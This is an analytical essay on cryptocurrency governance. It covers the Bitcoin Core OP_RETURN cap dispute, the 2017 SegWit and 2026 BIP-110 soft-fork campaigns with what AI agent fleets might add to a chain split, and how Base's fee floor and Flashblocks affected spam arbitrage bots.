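The opponents' best evidence was the same scarcity of large outputs. If only about one OP_RETURN output in 115,000 exceeded the cap, the cap seemed to be working. The developers conceded in their statement that filters had discouraged wasteful uses in the past, and Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Core or Bitcoin Knots* mentions a common account in which the early limits drove some projects to other networks and helped lead to Ethereum. Chris Guida, writing as cguida6, compared a filter to a fence that makes it look as though nobody wants to trespass. Poinsot replied that large outputs might be rare simply because inscriptions are much cheaper.

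Opponents also objected to changing a default for everyone because of one company's plans. Citrea needed 144 bytes, and the new cap was almost 700 times that. The harm the change was meant to prevent was also small. BitcoinMechanic estimated that fake keys from bridges like Citrea's would add a few kilobytes a year to the database of unspent coins, to which inscriptions had already added 8 gigabytes. On this view, developers who cared about the database would filter inscriptions first. That is a fair criticism of relying so heavily on the database argument, but it doesn't show that a larger cap would do any damage.

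Luke Dashjr had tried to filter inscriptions in 2023 with a patch that extended the data limit to the witness, according to *Capture* (hodlonaut, 2026), a partisan investigation of Bitcoin Core. Maintainers closed the patch in January 2024, with twelve reviewers opposed to the idea and nine in favor. BitcoinMechanic asked why controversy had been enough to stop that patch but not this one. Zhao answered that people who store data can switch methods at once, while a new filter takes at least six months to reach users. She added that filtering was controversial among contributors, most of whom did not consider it a priority. The two cases differed in who objected, so an operator who writes no code could reasonably conclude that operators' opposition counted for less than contributors' opposition.

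Demand may also not last, which is another weakness in following it. In 2023 Rodarmor put miners' revenue from inscriptions at $121 million over ten months, and Todd called inscriptions a very significant source of fees. By hodlonaut's count, inscriptions paid miners only 184 BTC in the 18 months to May 2026, less than 0.08% of the 232,200 BTC paid in block subsidies. Developers had refused to filter inscriptions in 2023, when they were popular, and the data remained in the database after most of the fees had gone.

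Provoost told opponents that their comments were "not votes", and Poinsot argued that a vocal group on one web page might not represent Bitcoin's users. Moderators banned some participants. But the protests saved the settings in May and won a further concession in September. Writing as bitschmidty (2025), in *docs*, Mike Schmidt proposed withdrawing the deprecation, mainly because many users wanted to keep the option. Schmidt directs Brink, an organization that funds some Bitcoin Core developers. Poinsot still thought the option was a prime candidate for removal but supported the change because removal had become unlikely.

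Towns supported it too, and estimated that a stricter setting might cost a miner 0.17% of revenue. This assumed that slower block relay would raise the share of the miner's blocks that lose a race to a competing block from 0.08% to 0.25%. Towns called avoiding that loss "picking up pennies", because growing competition among miners had cut revenue by 19.5% since May. Chow merged Schmidt's change just before October. Protos' *Bitcoin Core drops OP_RETURN deprecation hours before v30 release month* described the merge as a slight victory for the dissenters. They had won a secure right to opt out, but the default stayed at 100,000 bytes.

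### Few large outputs, many new Knots nodes

The Bitcoin educator Jimmy Song predicted in June that outputs over 83 bytes would "increase significantly", according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* (2025). *Recent OP_RETURN output statistics* (2026) covers blocks from September 22, 2025, to February 11, 2026, including about 18 days before the October release.

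| | Early June to September 22, 2025 | September 22, 2025, to February 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | 15,003,149 OP_RETURN outputs | 24,362,310 transactions with OP_RETURN outputs |
| Number over 83 bytes | 131 | 396 |
| Share over 83 bytes | 0.0009% | 0.0016% |
| Average per day | about 1.2 | about 2.8 |

The daily number of these transactions more than doubled but remained tiny. The 396 transactions carried 2.1 megabytes of OP_RETURN data, or 0.44% of all such data in the period. Half carried less than 210 bytes, while a tenth carried more than 10,000. The old limit seems not to have been holding back much demand, at least at the prices of those months. The figures don't justify the urgency of raising it either, since few projects used the space developers had opened.

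The political effect was much larger. Operators who disliked the change could switch to Dashjr's Bitcoin Knots, which kept a low cap. Knots grew from about 2% of reachable nodes before the dispute to about 20% by some counts in late 2025 and early 2026. Blockchain.News' *Bitcoin Knots Share Drops to 8.4% on Bitnod.es Data* (2025) reported a lower share, 8.4%, from a different crawler on November 26, 2025. In Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026), from February 23, the two labeled Knots releases among the ten most common programs made up 9.6% of 25,199 nodes, and less common Knots versions would add to that. One person can run many nodes, so none of these figures measures how many people switched. Most of the public counters stopped updating in the spring of 2026 after the Bitnodes domain expired, according to Protos' *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* (2026).

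Even if 20% of nodes really did filter large outputs, they would do little to stop them. Bitcoin Magazine estimated that filtering would need perhaps 95% of nodes to work, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. A node makes eight outgoing connections for transactions by default, so nodes average about sixteen neighbors, counting incoming connections. In a randomly connected network, a transaction can spread widely if each node that relays it has, on average, more than one neighbor that will also relay it. That requires only about 1 in 16 nodes, or 6%, so about 94% would have to filter. By February 2026, versions 30.0 and 30.2 alone accounted for 19% of reachable nodes.

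The growth of Knots also did not persuade Bitcoin Core's developers to restore the old default. On January 6, 2026, the contributor bensig, who had supported lifting the cap until that day, opened a pull request to go back to 80 bytes. Bensig cited the 20% figure and hoped to heal a serious rift. Another contributor, pinheadmz, closed the pull request 22 minutes later as a duplicate of earlier discussions. By then, other opponents of lifting the cap had proposed a soft fork called BIP-110, which would change the consensus rules to make large data outputs invalid even if a miner accepted them.

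## Two attempts to change Bitcoin's rules by running nodes, 2017 and 2026

A relay filter fails if a few nodes and miners ignore it. A consensus rule is stronger because nodes that enforce it reject any block that breaks it, along with every block built on that one. Supporters of Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110 (BIP-110) tried to create such a rule through a user-activated soft fork, in which nodes reject any block whose miner has not signaled support. Miners signal by setting one bit in the block's header. If enough of the people who accept bitcoin run such nodes, a miner who refuses to signal earns coins that are hard to sell. BIP-110's supporters pointed to 2017, when an earlier campaign of this kind seemed to have worked.

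### SegWit and the New York Agreement

Until 2017 a Bitcoin block could hold at most one megabyte, and users disagreed bitterly about raising the limit. Jameson Lopp's *BIP-110 Post Mortem* reduces the dispute to a choice between cheap transactions and cheap validation, since bigger blocks lower fees but make a node more expensive to run. Bitcoin Core's developers favored SegWit, a soft fork that moves signatures into a separate structure called the witness and counts them at a quarter of their size, so blocks could hold more without breaking old software. Nodes would start enforcing SegWit once miners signaled for it in 95% of the blocks in a two-week period, but few miners did at first. Some may have privately objected because SegWit was incompatible with a form of ASICBoost, a shortcut that makes mining hardware more efficient.

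Two groups tried to break the deadlock in the spring of 2017. Supporters of SegWit proposed BIP 148. Starting August 1, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Bitcoin Core already contained the SegWit code, so BIP 148 only had to trigger it. If miners complied, the share of blocks signaling for SegWit would pass 95% and ordinary nodes would begin enforcing it as well.

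Meanwhile, companies and miners signed the New York Agreement, promising SegWit first and then a hard fork to double the block size limit. The plan became known as SegWit2x. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, miners with 84% of the network's computing power (its hash power) supported the agreement, as did major exchanges, other large firms, and some large holders.

In July miners adopted BIP 91, which made SegWit signals compulsory once 80% of hash power agreed. By August 1 the BIP 148 nodes had no blocks left to reject, and SegWit took effect later that month. Also in August, another group split off to create Bitcoin Cash, a separate coin with larger blocks. In November the organizers of SegWit2x canceled the hard fork, saying it lacked enough consensus. The signatories of the New York Agreement thus got SegWit, which many other people also wanted, but not the larger blocks they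 had planned.

### Why 84% of hash power was not enough

Futures prices offer the most direct explanation. The exchange Bitfinex listed contracts on the coins that SegWit2x and Bitcoin Unlimited, another plan for larger blocks, would create. Traders sold both heavily. A mining chip can work on only one side of a split at a time. If the new coin had sold for a fifth of the old one's price at equal difficulty, a miner who kept to the agreement would have earned about a fifth as much as one who mined the old coin. The contracts also let holders express a view before any split, when they usually have little influence. But the markets were small, and their prices reflected only the views of people who chose to trade.

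Exchanges reinforced the traders' preference for the old rules, as the large majority chose to list the forks under separate symbols. The coin under the old rules would keep bitcoin's name and ticker, and anyone who wanted the new coin would have to seek it out. Bitcoin Core's developers also influenced the outcome by publicizing bugs in Bitcoin Unlimited and by not adopting the hard fork, which meant its organizers had to persuade users to replace their software. These explanations are compatible, and traders may have sold the SegWit2x contracts partly because the developers opposed it. No one has a good way to measure how much each factor contributed.

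It is harder to say whether the threat of BIP 148 made miners accept SegWit. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* calls its impact minimal, since major exchanges were neutral or spoke against it, and Lopp points out that it never triggered. But a threat can work without being carried out, and BIP 91 took effect only about a week before BIP 148's deadline. The miners who had signed the New York Agreement also had another reason to signal for SegWit, because the agreement promised it.

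James Hilliard argued in *User Activated Soft Fork Split Protection* (June 2017) that either economic support or hash power could make a lasting split unlikely, because miners will mine whichever chain is most profitable. SegWit had both by late July, so it is a poor test of what a campaign by node operators can do alone.

### BIP-110's threat to miners

BIP-110 came much closer to being that test. Dathon Ohm's specification, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (2025), credits Luke Dashjr with the original draft. For about a year, the proposal would invalidate any block containing OP_RETURN outputs over 83 bytes, most other outputs over 34 bytes, or single pieces of data over 256 bytes. Coins that existed before activation would be exempt. Ohm conceded that people could still store a file by splitting it into small pieces, but wanted to make this more expensive and show that it was unwelcome.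 According to Lopp, within about three hours of the draft's publication, Peter Todd had stored its full text in a transaction that obeyed the proposed rules.

The threshold was 55% of blocks in a two-week period, or 1,109 of 2,016, instead of the usual 95%. Ohm argued that the lower figure was justified because the problem was urgent and the rules were temporary. More unusually, BIP-110 nodes would activate the rules even if signaling fell short. They would reject every non-signaling block from height 961,632 to 963,647 and start enforcing the data limits at 965,664, around September 1, 2026. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a change proposed through a rival program normally fades away if miners don't reach its threshold. BIP-110's supporters would instead end up on their own chain.

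Supporters expected miners to prevent that. A soft fork's blocks are valid under the old rules, so if the BIP-110 chain ever had more computing work behind it, all nodes would switch to it. Miners on the other chain would then lose every reward they had earned since the split. BIP-110 nodes would never switch to the other chain. Signaling costs a miner almost nothing, while losing a block means losing its 3.125 BTC subsidy, so supporters thought miners would signal to be safe. Some predicted that once 30–40% of hash power signaled, the rest would quickly follow.

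*BIP110 Monitor & Simulator* (orangesurf, July 2026) explains why this reasoning reverses when enforcing miners are a minority. Their chain is then expected to stay behind the majority chain, so it poses little danger to everyone else, while the enforcing nodes cut themselves off from the rest of the network.

A proposal that reached 55% might still have been in this position, because miners can signal support without enforcing the rules. If a tenth of that hash power had done so, only 49.5% of the total would have enforced them. Lopp had warned in February that the low threshold greatly increased the risk of a split. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin's BIP110 Moment* explained that users of the original chain could also protect themselves from a late reversal by manually marking one block on the BIP-110 chain as invalid, so that their nodes would never switch to that chain.

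Supporters of BIP-110 found the node count more encouraging than the block count. In March, *BIP 110 update v0.4.1 release and implementation submitted to Bitcoin Core* (2026) reported that the BIP-110 software had reached over 8% of listening nodes in two months, and suggested that the rules might activate within weeks. Of the more than 4,000 blocks mined that month, four signaled support.

### Two blocks and a stalled chain

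Signaling for BIP-110 stayed rare. In the last two-week period before the deadline, 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signaled for it, Mathew Di Salvo reported in *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow*. On Saturday, August 8, the first block at height 961,632 arrived without the signal. BIP-110 nodes rejected it and waited for another block at that height.

A small mining group called Roughnecks produced that block and the next one, then stopped. By Sunday afternoon the BIP-110 chain had gone about 17 hours without a block and was 111 blocks behind. None of the first 113 blocks on the main chain had signaled. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, said 99.85% of hash power was on the main chain.

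Some of the hash power remaining on the new chain may have been there by accident. The mining pool Ocean, whose team supported BIP-110, told customers that those who let it choose their blocks might have been working on the new chain while believing they were mining bitcoin. Ocean promised to pay them what they would have earned on the main chain. Most miners let a pool build their blocks, so the pool's default can commit their hash power to a rule they have never considered.

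The way Bitcoin sets mining difficulty kept the minority chain from recovering. Miners make guesses until one meets a target, and every 2,016 blocks the software adjusts the target so that blocks arrive about ten minutes apart. Slow blocks therefore delay the adjustment. After a split, both chains start with the difficulty set for their combined hash power. A chain that keeps a share *s* of that power finds a block every 10/*s* minutes on average and reaches its next adjustment after as much as 14/*s* days. The BIP-110 chain faced nearly the full wait because it split off at the start of an adjustment period.

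| Share of the earlier hash power | Average time between blocks | Time to complete 2,016 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 50 minutes | 10 weeks |
| 2.53% | 6.6 hours | 18 months |
| 1% | 17 hours | 3.8 years |
| 0.15% | 4.6 days | 26 years |

Even a difficulty adjustment would not have solved the problem, because Bitcoin lowers difficulty by at most a factor of four at a time. Miners also have to wait 100 blocks before spending a reward, which would take about 15 months at 0.15% of the earlier hash power. Staying on the chain therefore meant paying for electricity to earn coins that nobody could sell until late 2027, and that might have no buyers then. Before the split, Antoine Poinsot had asked orangesurf why anyone would spend a couple of hundred thousand dollars' worth of work on "a dying chain".

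On August 9, Jon Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking BIP-110 as closed, which any community member may do if nobody objects for four weeks. Greg Tonoski objected within half an hour, saying the rules were in force, an estimated 18,000 nodes supported them, and he was still accepting payments. Anthony Towns suggested waiting 18 to 28 days after the last valid BIP-110 block, since a chain with blocks that far apart would take 100 to 150 years to reach its next difficulty adjustment. Murch (2026), also in *BIP 110*, replied that the Bitcoin network had rejected the soft fork. By then the main chain had grown by 134 blocks.

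Roughnecks later resumed mining. Lopp counted four blocks in all, but *Draft BIP*, a later proposal by Dashjr, puts the last block under the old mining algorithm at height 961,639, which makes eight. The chain then switched to BLAKE2b, an algorithm that existing Bitcoin mining machines cannot run, and the target became about four million times easier in one step. This hard fork left the people who had set out to tighten Bitcoin's rules with a separate coin.

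The main chain's rules did not change. BIP-110 nodes had adopted new ones, and calling their chain Bitcoin did not oblige anyone to accept its coins. Dashjr, however, says the miners broke valid rules and created an altcoin, which he calls "Spamcoin". Ohm accused the large pools of colluding in a secret hard fork, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*.

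### Economic nodes

Tonoski's objection included a number of nodes and a claim to be accepting payments. Payments are a better measure of influence, because the power of an economic node, such as an exchange, grows with the payments it receives. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists' nodes receive 1 BTC a day in total and one exchange's node receives 1,000 BTC. If the hobbyists reject a miner's block, the miner can still sell the coins at the exchange, but if the exchange rejects it, the miner loses a major buyer.

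The idea fits what happened in 2026. The largest company backing BIP-110 was Ocean, one of the smaller mining pools. Saylor and Blockstream's Adam Back opposed the proposal, mainly because of its activation method. Strategy's *110 Reasons BIP 110 Is a Bad Idea* argued that the danger comes from "economically significant participants" enforcing different rules, and few such participants enforced BIP-110. On August 20, Crowdfund Insider's *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split and Replay Risks Back into Focus* reported that the minority chain still had no exchange listings or liquidity.

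Earlier market evidence had also suggested that BIP-110 would fail. The only working prediction market on the proposal attracted 4.6 BTC in total, and its prices mostly implied a chance of success below 20%. Nobody accepted Lopp's public offer of a futures contract on the two coins. The lack of buyers is consistent with the lack of listings, but it is weaker evidence than the 2017 futures because some supporters refused on the ground that gambling is immoral, and Lopp fiercely opposed the proposal.

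Hash power and economic weight were on the same side in 2026, so we cannot tell from that episode which mattered more. SegWit2x is more informative because it failed even though most hash power supported it. Its failure is also some evidence against the simple theory that exchanges alone decide which coin is bitcoin, since major economic nodes had also backed it by signing the New York Agreement.

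One answer is that much of an exchange's influence depends on its customers. It can reject a block or assign a ticker symbol, but it can't make customers buy the coin it prefers, and it risks losing them if it tries. The firms had also only signed promises, while the futures traders had money at stake. SegWit2x never reached a split, so no exchange had to refuse a payment to support it.

Large holdings were not enough either. Lopp recalls that Bitcoin Cash had the support of the billionaires Roger Ver and Jihan Wu and of Bitmain, the largest maker of mining hardware, which exchanged a lot of bitcoin for the new coin. They created a lasting alternative but did not persuade most Bitcoin users to switch. Economic weight seems to have the most influence when it is spread across many parties who would rather stay together, and in both disputes that favored the existing rules.

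Exchanges also had little need to use their power in 2026. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, their influence is greatest after a proposal reaches its threshold. BIP-110 never reached its threshold, so most exchanges didn't have to choose. The paper's claim about timing is a qualitative judgment, and it would be difficult to test because outsiders usually can't see which software an exchange runs.

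### What agents could bring to a split

A fleet of AI agents could easily run thousands of nodes, but doing so would give it very little power to enforce a rule. In 2017, Jared Lee Richardson, debating Hilliard in *User Activated Soft Fork Split Protection*, had already observed that one person can fake many nodes, which are "cheap but not free to run". Large numbers of nodes still have some value as publicity. BIP-110's author cited its growing share of nodes when asking Bitcoin Core to include the new rules, although a bot soon closed both pull requests.

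Accepting payments would give a fleet more influence. If agents sold enough services for bitcoin and refused coins from one side of a split, miners on that side would lose customers. But the agents' software would have to check the rules itself. Many applications rely on a company that runs nodes for them, and *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* counts such companies as economic nodes. A million agents using one of these companies would add to its influence without having any say in the rules it enforces.

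Holdings matter in a similar way, and agents could have a speed advantage. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* estimates that people who hold their own keys can respond to a split within minutes, while institutional investors take from a few days to two weeks and companies at least four weeks. Exchange-traded funds may not respond at all. BlackRock's prospectus for its bitcoin fund lets the sponsor choose which chain to recognize and commits the fund to abandoning the other coin.

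Prices depend on those who trade, so a fast seller with moderate holdings can affect prices more than a much larger holder who can't act. If a fleet of agents sold one coin and bought the other in the first hours, miners might move toward the more valuable chain before the institutions decided. This would require an exchange willing to list both coins and a safe way to sell only one of them. BIP-110 did not provide such a way, so a transaction on either chain could also be valid on the other, and a seller might give up both coins at once.

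Disrupting a soft fork that exchanges have not adopted would take much less money. If miners have signaled for a new rule but most exchanges still run the old software, an agent could offer a high fee for a transaction that breaks the rule. If a miner included it in a block, the exchanges would accept the block and the upgraded nodes would reject it. Other miners might build on that block because they could still sell their coins, and the chain would then split. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, the sender need not be important, since trying this costs little. The tactic would fail against a rule that the exchanges enforced, because the miner would have nowhere to sell the reward.

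## Trading bots and the fee floor on Base

Base is a rollup that records its data on Ethereum and belongs to Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange. Coinbase can change the price of every transaction on Base by itself, whereas anyone who wants a new rule in Bitcoin has to persuade miners, node operators or exchanges. A single sequencer, the computer that orders transactions, determines what goes into every Base block.

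In 2025 trading bots used so much of Base's capacity that its engineers changed several settings. One change was a minimum fee, which they raised 25-fold in eleven weeks. The bots' operators had not asked for any changes. These bots are ordinary programs, not AI agents, but researchers have measured their effect on the protocol unusually closely.

### Why it pays to guess

People trade tokens on Base through pools, which are programs that hold two or more tokens and set prices based on the amounts they hold. A large purchase in one pool raises the token's price there but not in other pools. An arbitrage bot then buys the token in a cheaper pool and sells it in the pool where the price rose, in one transaction.

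Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, distinguish two ways of finding these trades. In one, a targeted bot works out the trade on its own computer and sends a transaction with the route already fixed. In one of their examples, a bot swapped 0.128 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for about 383 dollar-backed tokens in one pool, swapped them back in another, and gained about 10 cents.

A probabilistic bot sends a transaction that searches for trades when the sequencer runs it. The transaction reads prices in dozens of pools, trades if it finds a profitable route and otherwise stops. Most attempts find nothing, and researchers call these spam. They still use gas, the unit in which Ethereum and its rollups measure computation.

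Guessing pays because a bot on Base can see so little. Base keeps pending transactions private, which protects users from traders who would jump in ahead of them. A bot therefore learns of a large purchase only when the sequencer publishes the result, and by then a rival has usually taken the profit. To win, the bot needs a transaction of its own just behind a purchase it can't see coming. Low fees let one success pay for hundreds of failures. A bot described in Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* failed about 350 times per success and used some 132 million gas each time, while a simple two-step trade needs about 200,000. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from getting transactions into the right order.)

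The effect of speed is less clear. In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) argue that fast blocks encourage bots to guess by leaving them little time to look before acting. But publishing results more often also gives targeted bots fresher information, which seems to have helped them when Base sped up in July 2025.

### Half the gas for a quarter of the fees

An upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made it much cheaper for rollups to record their data, and Base raised its capacity many times over. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, studied who used the added capacity on Base and two other rollups. They looked for transactions that traded in a loop at a profit, identified the contracts (programs on the chain) behind them, and counted every transaction sent to those contracts between August 2023 and May 2025.

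In the first quarter of 2025, trading bots used 51% of Base's gas and paid 23% of its fees. Only 6.3% of their transactions that queried a liquidity pool went on to trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum itself, where failed attempts are expensive. One contract made 51,864 trades, and 50,861 of them began with the same two-byte message, far too short to specify a trade.

Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of trading, got a similar result with a different method. It counted transactions that checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens, and found that they used about 56% of gas in February 2025. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's throughput grew by 11 million gas per second, and spam used almost all of the increase. Flashbots traced the profits and concluded that two entities produced over 80% of the spam. The company promotes its own auction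 as the solution, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Its data also showed non-spam activity growing again after February.

The largest dataset comes from Wu, who did part of the work as an intern at Flashbots, and Öz, who works there. They followed 4,365 bot addresses from June 2025 through February 2026 and counted 21.4 million successful trades and 985.6 million failed attempts. Tracing a billion transactions was impractical, so they traced up to 50 successful trades per bot per week to see which pools each transaction had read before trading. Bots that read more pools than they used made 23% of the successful trades and 95% of the failed attempts. In most weeks only 30 to 50 of these bots were active, and together they sent about 20 million failed transactions a week.

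The labels come from successful trades, so Wu and Öz have to assume that a bot's failures came from the same method. Bots that never succeeded are missing. Neither problem is likely to change the main result that a few dozen programs used about a fifth of a major network's capacity.

### The zero-profit condition

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why there are so many failures. In the model, a block contains one trading opportunity worth *r*, and bots send *S* attempts, each using *s* units of gas at a price of *g*. The opportunity is equally likely to appear in any of *S* + 1 places: before the first attempt, between two attempts or after the last one. An attempt catches it unless it appears after the last one, so the bots together earn an average of *r* × *S*/(*S* + 1), or *r*/(*S* + 1) per attempt.

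Bots keep adding attempts while an attempt earns more than its fee of *s* × *g*. They stop when

*r*/(*S* + 1) = *s* × *g*, so *S* = *r*/(*s* × *g*) − 1.

Gas is priced in wei, and a wei is a billionth of a billionth of an ETH. If an opportunity is worth 0.00001 ETH (2 cents at $2,000 per ETH) and each attempt to capture it uses 277,000 gas, an attempt costs about 0.000000055 ETH at a gas price of 200,000 wei. In the model, bots make about 180 attempts at that price and about 6 at 5 million wei. They spend slightly less than the opportunity is worth in both cases, so a higher minimum fee brings the operator no extra income from bots, but the network no longer has to run most of their attempts.

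Extra capacity has the same effect as a lower price. Everyone on Base pays a base fee per unit of gas and can add a priority fee for a better place in the block. The base fee rises when blocks use more gas than a target and falls when they use less. If the target is well above what ordinary users need, the base fee falls until bots make up the difference.

The model assumes that anyone can enter and that competition removes all profit. This is doubtful if two entities made most of the spam, and Wu and Öz suspect that bots keep a large surplus. In the model, the effect of a fee also depends on its size relative to *r*. If trading becomes twice as lucrative, doubling the fee leaves the number of attempts unchanged.

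### A smaller target and faster blocks

In mid-2025, Base engineers Raghuvanshi and Bland (2025) called the network's target of 35 million gas per second bloated in *Scaling Base in 2025*. It exceeded what ordinary traffic needed, and they were seeing more spam. They planned to cut the target to 25 million while raising the hard limit from 70 to 75 million, so that Base could still absorb sudden bursts. Spam was only one of their reasons. They also wanted fees to respond faster to congestion and worried about how much data Ethereum could record. They mentioned a minimum base fee as an idea to explore.

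Base cut the target on June 18. Over the next 30 days, gas used by spam fell by 34%, but other gas use fell by 24%, so spam's share of the total only went from 37% to 34%. Some of the fall in other gas use may have had nothing to do with the cut. Even so, a smaller target doesn't single out spam, because it makes block space scarcer for everyone.

On July 7 Base introduced Flashblocks, partial blocks published every 200 milliseconds, so users no longer had to wait two seconds for a full block. Coinbase wanted to attract high-frequency trading, games and social apps, according to The Block's *Base activates Flashblocks, slashing block times to 200ms in Ethereum scaling race*. But the change hurt bots that search widely for trades, because the earliest partial blocks have little room. A transaction that reads dozens of pools may not fit, while a smaller, targeted one does.

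Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after Flashblocks. The number of active wide-searching bots fell from 782 to 157, and the heaviest searchers were the ones that left. But the remaining bots and new arrivals tried more often. Failed attempts per bot rose from about 72,000 a week to 315,000, and the total rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. Flashblocks made heavy attempts less likely to win but did not make attempts more expensive.

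It's hard to say how much of the drop in bots Flashblocks caused. The number of wide-searching bots active each week had already fallen from 309 in mid-June to 125 by July 6, probably because a boom in tokens associated with AI agents was ending. The cut in the gas target also happened during the four "before" weeks. But the number of bots kept falling, to 38 three weeks after the launch, even though arbitrage as a whole was recovering, which suggests that Flashblocks had some effect.

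Such bots return quickly when there is money to make, as a brief surge in September showed. Two new tokens launched, and 504 wide-searching bots were active over four weeks, 464 of them only in those weeks. In the model's terms, *r* had jumped without a similar jump in the price. The surge produced 147 million failed attempts.

### Five steps of the fee floor

Base set a minimum base fee on December 4, 2025, and raised it four times by February 19, 2026, according to Base's *Configuration Changelog*. A wide-searching bot's cost depends mainly on its failures. These bots failed 934.3 million times and succeeded 4.87 million times, or 192 failures per success. A typical failure used 277,000 gas, so the bots used about 53 million gas on failures for each success. That much gas costs about 0.00001 ETH at a base fee of 200,000 wei per gas, and about 0.00027 ETH at 5 million wei, or 53 cents at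 $2,000 per ETH. These figures exclude priority fees and the charge for recording data on Ethereum.

The table combines this calculation with the before-and-after comparisons by Wang and colleagues. For each step, they compared daily averages from that step until the next with daily averages over an equally long period just before the step.

| Date | Floor (wei per unit of gas) | Minimum cost of 192 failures (ETH) | Change in spam gas | Change in other gas |
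|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2025 | 200,000 | 0.00001 | −40% | +9% |
| December 18, 2025 | 500,000 | 0.00003 | −55% | +19% |
| January 22, 2026 | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | +104% | −6% |
| February 2, 2026 | 2,000,000 | 0.00011 | +48% | −6% |
| February 19, 2026 | 5,000,000 | 0.00027 | −20% | −3% |

Spam's share of gas fell from 27% to about 10% over the whole period and mostly stayed below 10% from March through June 2026. The evidence from individual steps is weaker. Spam rose after two of them, probably because volatile prices created more opportunities. The "before" period for December 18 includes about three weeks without any floor, and The Cryptonomist's *Base mainnet fee adjustment and gasLimit update scheduled for December 18* (2025) reported that Base would change its block gas settings in the same hour. The last comparison covers only nine days.

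The first two steps are also puzzling. Wide-searching bots spent an average of 0.000253 ETH per success over the nine months, so the first floor made up only about 4% of their usual costs. It should have driven out few of them, unless many paid far less than the average in quiet hours, when the base fee would otherwise have dropped close to zero. Slow arbitrage in late December probably accounts for part of the fall.

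The final floor of 5 million wei per unit of gas was a serious cost for bots, but not a prohibitive one. In early 2025, when bots were using half of Base's gas, they paid a median of 4.7 million wei per unit. If trading became that lucrative again, much of the spam would probably return. Arbitrum, another large rollup, doubled its own floor to 20 million wei in January 2026, four times Base's final level, but spam still used 20% of its gas over the next 90 days, compared with 22% before.

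Bots adapted to the fee floor differently from how they had adapted to Flashblocks. Those that made small trades and failed often were the most likely to leave. Among the bots that stayed, trading volume per attempt rose from $0.36 to $0.87 around the first step and from $0.46 to $1.31 around the last. The median number of price checks they made within a transaction before trading also rose, from 14 to 21. Between late November and late February, the number of wide-searching bots fell from 42 to 35, but their share of all active bots fell from 22% to 8% because the number of targeted bots grew.

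### What ordinary users pay

Base estimates that the final floor costs about $0.002 for a transaction of 200,000 gas. Someone who made ten such transactions a day would pay about $7 a year. The bot in the calculation above pays about 266 times as much per successful trade, because it also pays for 192 failures. A floor can therefore burden bots heavily even if Base doesn't identify them.

Users may be worse off by less than the full amount of the floor. Flashbots argued that spam was already raising everyone's fees by keeping blocks full, so the floor partly replaces a cost that the bots had imposed. Users who need almost free transactions have the most reason to object. A plain transfer of dollar-backed tokens costs about 0.04 cents at the floor, which is trivial on a purchase but about 40% of a 0.1-cent payment. Flashbots said that even the old fees were pricing out tiny payments between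 software agents, among other uses.

In an online discussion of Wu and Öz's paper, a commenter asked why Base didn't raise the fee floor another tenfold, since a transfer would still cost less than half a cent. Wu and Öz agreed that this would make wide searching unviable and remove about 95% of the spam in their data. But targeted bots would still fail whenever a rival reached a trade first, and these failures might increase if more bots switched to targeted searching. They favor an auction for these trades, which would also let the sequencer collect more of the profit.

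Base has since changed other settings while keeping the floor at 5 million wei. In May 2026 it capped a single transaction at about 16.8 million gas, mainly to match Ethereum. On November 5 it began producing a full block every 200 milliseconds and retired Flashblocks. Its gas target is now 8 million per block, or 40 million per second, higher than the target its engineers had called bloated. Base can offer that much capacity without the price falling toward zero because it has a price floor.

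It also offers "validity transactions", which could make some guessing unnecessary. The sender attaches a condition, such as a change in the data a contract stores, and the sequencer includes the transaction only if the condition holds. According to Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*, the sender pays no execution fee for a transaction that never gets into a block. A bot could then wait for an opportunity for free instead of paying to check for it repeatedly. This would be a concession to bots, though it helps only those that know in advance which change to wait for.

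### One operator, and a rule the bots didn't want

Base's operator could act quickly because it needed little cooperation. Introducing the fee floor required a software upgrade, but later increases did not. Optimism, which developed the software Base was built on, tells operators to change the floor with a single command from the address that owns the system's settings. Bitcoin Core's developers, by contrast, could only release software with a lower relay fee and wait for thousands of node operators to install it. A Bitcoin user who dislikes a relay rule can also look for a miner who will ignore it. Base has only one sequencer, so a bot has to pay the floor or trade somewhere else.

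Coinbase had some reason not to act, because it runs the sequencer and keeps the fees. Before Flashblocks, over 60% of the priority fees that arbitrage bots paid came from failed attempts. Others carried much of the burden. Every node had to run the failed transactions, and Etherscan, a widely used service for looking up transactions, announced that it would end free API access to its Base data because of infrastructure costs. Node operators and data services got none of the fees and could not change the price, so they could only complain or withdraw.

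Base might have introduced a floor even without the bots. Optimism recommends one because a base fee that falls too low takes a long time to recover when demand returns, and users have to outbid one another in the meantime. But Optimism recommends a floor of 100,000 wei, and Base went to fifty times that. Wang and colleagues note that Base also cited spam when it raised the floor. The bots therefore had a large influence on how high the floor was set.

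That influence worked against the bots that caused it. Each bot gained from sending one more attempt, and holding back would have left the trade to a rival. Two entities responsible for 80% of the spam might have seen that restraint would keep their costs down, but they would have had to trust each other and keep newcomers out. Targeted bots benefited most, though they had done little to provoke the changes. Their average success rate rose from 36% to 44% after Flashblocks.

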